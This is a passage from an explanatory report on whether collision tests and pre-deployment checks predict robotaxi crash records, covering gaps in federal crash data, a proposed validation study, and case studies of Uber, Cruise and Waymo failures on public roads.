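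The tests compare Waymo with an attentive driver, while the crash-rate comparisons use all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. A car could have far fewer crashes than the average driver mainly because it avoids those caused by drinking or speeding, even if it handled a sudden conflict no better than an attentive driver.

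The tests largely leave out some types of crash that Waymo's cars still have. The collision count excludes impacts that don't involve the front of the Waymo car and any that happen while it is stationary. The tests also don't estimate whether a car that brakes hard to avoid one collision will be hit from behind. On the road, 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes were front-to-rear, and in the IIHS data the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

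Waymo says that the crash data serve as a check after deployment on its whole safety process, which includes the collision tests. This is a weaker claim than saying that its test scores predicted its crash record.

### Gaps in public crash data

Outsiders can make this comparison for Waymo only because the company chooses to publish its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily releases its driverless mileage.

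Even for Waymo, the federal crash data took a lot of work to analyze. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from all companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of those incidents, mostly because they happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly every description, and all of some. A phrase such as "minor damage" could mean a scratch or something much worse. The database also did not distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only give advice.

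The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the database, has since raised the damage threshold for reports, which should remove many trivial incidents. Its researchers are cautious about what they conclude from the data. Espeland (2026) presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes and stated that it contained no safety claims.

In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS asked for standardised mileage reports and closer alignment with other crash databases. Teoh and colleagues want mileage broken down by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. Waymo supports better reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

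The need for better monitoring is becoming more urgent as other fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. KIRO 7 reported that federal regulators had cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides with up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years, subject to state and local approval. Tesla has driverless cars in Texas and Florida, but Understanding Robots found no good data yet on their safety record.

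### A study that could settle the question

A proper study of whether test scores predict crashes would begin before launch. An outside body would give several developers' systems the same tests, score mechanical skill and road judgement separately, and store the results where nobody could change them. It would write down in advance which crashes it would count and how it would adjust for different roads. After a year or two of driverless service, independent researchers would compare the scores with the crash rates.

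With only two developers, a useless test would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. With four the chance is 1 in 24, and with five it is 1 in 120. The crash rates would also need to be fairly precise. If one fleet had Waymo's rate in the IIHS study and another had twice that rate, each would need to drive about 19 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The developers would have to retest each major software release and report its miles separately. They would also need to record when remote staff helped, so that researchers could see whether a system with a poor judgement score avoided crashes by requesting help more often.

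The study could not include systems that had clearly failed, because putting them on the road without a driver would endanger people. If every system that launched had nearly the same high score, even a good test would appear to predict little. Researchers could reduce this problem by using tests hard enough to produce different scores among the systems that passed, and by including supervised fleets as a separate group. They would have to treat the supervised results cautiously, since a safety driver prevents some of the crashes the study is meant to count.

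The judgement score would need its own analysis. If it helped predict crashes among systems with similar skill scores, that would be direct evidence that the test measured something useful beyond braking and steering. If it did not, the test might be measuring the wrong thing, or differences in judgement might show up in blocked streets and calls for remote help instead of crashes, so the researchers would need to record those too.

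## What failed on the road after testing

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were picking up children. Nobody has reported a collision, so a study that counted only crashes would miss most of what went wrong in these encounters. Individual cases like this can show what the tests missed, and whether the fault lay in mechanical skill or in judgement. Two older cases, in which other companies' cars killed or badly injured a pedestrian, are a useful starting point.

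### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was on its second lap of an established test route, with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber's procedures for assessing risk.

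The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 m away. By the braking figures used earlier, the car needed about 37 m to stop from 44 mph. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. It discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

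The unstable classification was a failure of skill, and the assumption that people cross only at crossings was a failure to anticipate. Both were easy to test for. Mcity's licensing test includes a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing as one of its 14 scenarios, and a crew could have staged it with one dummy and a bicycle. Simulation could also have shown the fault. When Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

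### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision, which is often sensible but here caused further harm. The car had little time to avoid the first impact, but it did not have to move again afterward. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

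Cruise had passed through all of California's permit stages. Its engineers were familiar with collisions, people lying in the road and pulling over, but the combination was unusual. A test could have included it only if it continued after the collision. Most tests of collision avoidance have no reason to continue, and a vehicle that collides in Mcity's licensing test fails whatever it does next. A track crew could have put a dummy partly under a stopped car and watched whether the car moved. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

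### Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, according to Education Week (2026). The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. Waymo described a fault to regulators in which its cars slowed or stopped for the bus but set off again too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release deployed widely in mid-September 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to get out of the way.

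These cars had detected the bus and braked for it, so the fault Waymo described was mainly one of judgement. Keeping out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but not when children may be crossing in front of it, which was a foreseeable situation.

The update had also removed an ability the cars had before. Waymo has not said why its usual checks for lost abilities missed this one. The checks may have included too few stopped school buses, or recorded a pass once the car stopped, before it moved off again. A simulator or track test could have shown the fault if it had kept the bus stationary for long enough. Mcity's 14 scenarios would not have caught it, because none includes a school bus.

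The public record comes mostly from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's account of its dealings with Waymo, and Audacy reported a later violation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys the release with the fault |
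| 22 September | In the first incident Waymo later links to the fault, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin district reports five violations since 5 November and demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
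| Early December | Waymo brings two cars to a session with the district's buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's total reaches 24 |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Waymo had not stopped, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported the district's statement that the company had refused. Waymo said that it safely navigated thousands of school bus encounters every week and was better around school buses than human drivers.

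That claim is hard to check. If "thousands" means 2,000 a week, the 24 violations in Austin and the nine that Education Week reports from Atlanta would be about one per 1,000 encounters over four months. The rate could be higher, since many incidents may have gone unrecorded, or lower, if there were more encounters. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's buses about 7,000 times a year, but nobody knows how often they stop as they should. Doing better than those drivers would also be a lower standard than careful driving, because a careful driver does not illegally pass a bus.

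### After the software fix

Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed the fix "following successful validation", but the recall filing does not describe the validation. Five violations between 5 and 20 November might have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, but this does not explain the later violations.

In early December, the Austin district offered its parking lot and buses for further testing. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session with seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed.

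Hafezizadeh called the session a test of the software, but Waymo described it as a meeting to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). If the session was mainly for data collection, the cars could not have improved until engineers had used the data, so violations soon afterwards do not show that the session was useless.

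As a test, the parking-lot session would have been too short to show much. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the cars would make 240 runs in four hours. If they failed in one run out of 1,000, testers would have about a 21 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They would need about 3,000 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Simulation could supply those runs, but it would help only if the simulated bus and traffic reproduced whatever caused the failure. A parking lot may also lack the other drivers who complicate a stop on a street.

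One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with several lanes in each direction. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

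The car stopped and requested human help, as Waymo's critics would want in an uncertain situation. The remote worker then misjudged the scene, though the software also accepted an answer that conflicted with a plainly visible stop arm. A track test of the car alone would have credited it for stopping. To catch this failure, Waymo would have had to test its staff as well, for example by showing them recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the worker misread the picture, had a poor view or answered in a hurry.

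NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, and a query is not a finding that the fix failed, as the news blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

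Those incidents show that the problem continued, but not that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Allowing for holidays, there could have been four times as many school weeks after the fix as before it. The weekly number of incidents might therefore have fallen by three-quarters, even with half of them coming after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That would be encouraging, although a car can break the law without being cited.

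### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, according to Waymo's data, its cars stopped 1,593 times during the outage. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts give a similar figure for the number of cars that stopped, but one car can stop several times.

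People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders.

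Waymo had prepared its cars for dead traffic lights, a situation covered in driver's handbooks. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's explanation, quoted by Stanford CIS, was that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company told Autonomous Vehicle International that the approach had worked in smaller outages.

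An invented example shows how such a system can work well for months and then break down within minutes. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening they get ten a minute and nobody waits long. If an outage raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes, probably at a junction. Waymo declined to tell city officials its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

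A track test with one car and one dead traffic light would have recorded a short pause and a safe crossing. Stopping to ask remote staff was reasonable for each car, but hundreds of cars doing it at once blocked the streets. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The software was also partly at fault, because it could not rely less on the remote staff when they were overloaded. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

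City-wide power cuts are rare but foreseeable. Simulation could have shown the problem if it had included the whole fleet, the traffic and the remote staff. Waymo could also have rehearsed with real staff and simulated requests, as emergency services do for disasters.

### Flood water and closed freeways

Waymo recalled its software twice more in the first half of 2026. The first recall followed an incident in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026) on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it.

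The vehicle evidently perceived enough to detect a possible hazard, but it didn't respond safely. A driver who suspects that a flood is too deep should stop before reaching it. The fault applied only to faster roads. Waymo's filing doesn't explain why, but stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because of traffic behind, and the software may have given that danger too much weight.

Driver's handbooks warn about floods, and a test site can flood a lane. Simulation could cover more depths and speeds, but the developer would first have to show that the simulated sensor data resembled data from real water. Waymo's immediate response was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction of the operational design domain reduces the danger but does not improve the car's judgement about water. The company was still working on a final remedy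 when it filed the recall in May.

The other recall concerned roadworks on freeways. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to the software prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or to both.

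A closed ramp is about as clear as a road sign can be, so missing it is a failure of skill, while driving between cones to avoid another hazard is a failure of judgement because workers may be on the other side. Testers could have staged both situations on a closed track with cones and signs. The remedy, which reached all the driverless cars by 29 June, improves recognition and changes the car's priorities. It also slows the car when it might be in a construction zone, which helps even when detection is uncertain.

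In both the freeway and school bus cases, Waymo corrected one cause, but its cars then made a similar mistake for another reason. Retesting the cars only in the situation where they had already failed would not have predicted either later failure.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Investigators have not yet decided whether the car did anything wrong. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether it was cautious enough for those surroundings. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

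Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that a model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted very well. But the comparison starts when the child appeared, so it doesn't address how fast a careful driver would have been going before then.

Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 88 per cent of the distance needed to stop from 17 mph, so the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been doing just under 16 mph and had braked at the same point. This does not prove that 17 mph was too fast, since the child might have appeared closer to the car, whatever its speed.

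### Handbook items and new combinations

The table leaves out Santa Monica because the facts are still in dispute.

| Failure | Testing beforehand | Foreseeable? | What failed | Could a track or simulator have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian killed | Road tests with a safety driver | Yes | Skill and anticipation | Yes, with one dummy |
| Cruise, pedestrian dragged | California's permit stages | The parts, more than the combination | Recognising the impact, then judgement | Yes, if the test continued after the collision |
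| Waymo, school buses | Checks of each release; "successful validation" of the fix | Yes | Mainly judgement, by software and by a remote worker | Yes for the software, if the bus stayed long enough; staff needed their own test |
| Waymo, power cut | Experience of smaller outages | Yes, though the scale was unusual | Fleet management and fallback | Only with the whole fleet and its staff |
| Waymo, flood | Not described in the recall report | Yes | Judgement | Yes, if the water was realistic |
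| Waymo, closed freeways | Not described for the original software | Yes | Skill and judgement | Yes, with signs and cones |

Five of the six failures involved situations covered in a driver's handbook: people crossing the road, school buses, dead traffic lights, floods and roadworks. This counts against the argument that the main danger comes from situations nobody could have listed. It suggests that the tests were incomplete and should have included more ordinary situations.

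A longer list of tests might still not have been enough. Waymo's software already had a routine for dead traffic lights, and its cars normally stopped for school buses. In the school bus fault and some of the freeway incidents, the software put one sensible aim ahead of another. It prioritised keeping out of a bus's way over waiting, and avoiding a hazard over staying out of roadworks. The cars could have passed separate tests of each rule.

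Testers can deliberately look for such conflicts between rules. If a vehicle follows 50 main rules, there are 1,225 possible pairs, and a simulator can stage several versions of every pair that can occur together. For school buses, testers would combine the rule about waiting with the rule about priority vehicles, then leave the bus there for a minute. The number of combinations grows quickly with group size, reaching 19,600 for groups of three, so some will always go untested. Cruise's failure was closer to one of these larger combinations, since it required another driver's crash, a person under the car and a misreading of the impact.

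### How failures become public

All four recent cases in the table are Waymo's. This does not make Waymo the worst operator, because it has a large driverless fleet and American law requires it to report recalls in some detail. Among other companies, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its robotaxis in Las Vegas misjudged what another car would do and collided with it. In August 2025, a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing fell into a construction pit with a passenger on board.

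Successes rarely appear in public records. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is an exception, and the company published it only after things had gone badly elsewhere in the city. A fault that engineers find in simulation and repair before release usually leaves no public trace. A recall notice for one missed fault would look the same whether Waymo's tests had caught one other serious fault or 99. The cases therefore show that tests miss some failures, including simple ones, but not what share they miss.

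Failures on the road are counted only if somebody records them. Austin could count its violations because it had put cameras on every bus. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations by Waymo cars around its buses. The cars may have driven better there, or fewer cameras may have been recording them.
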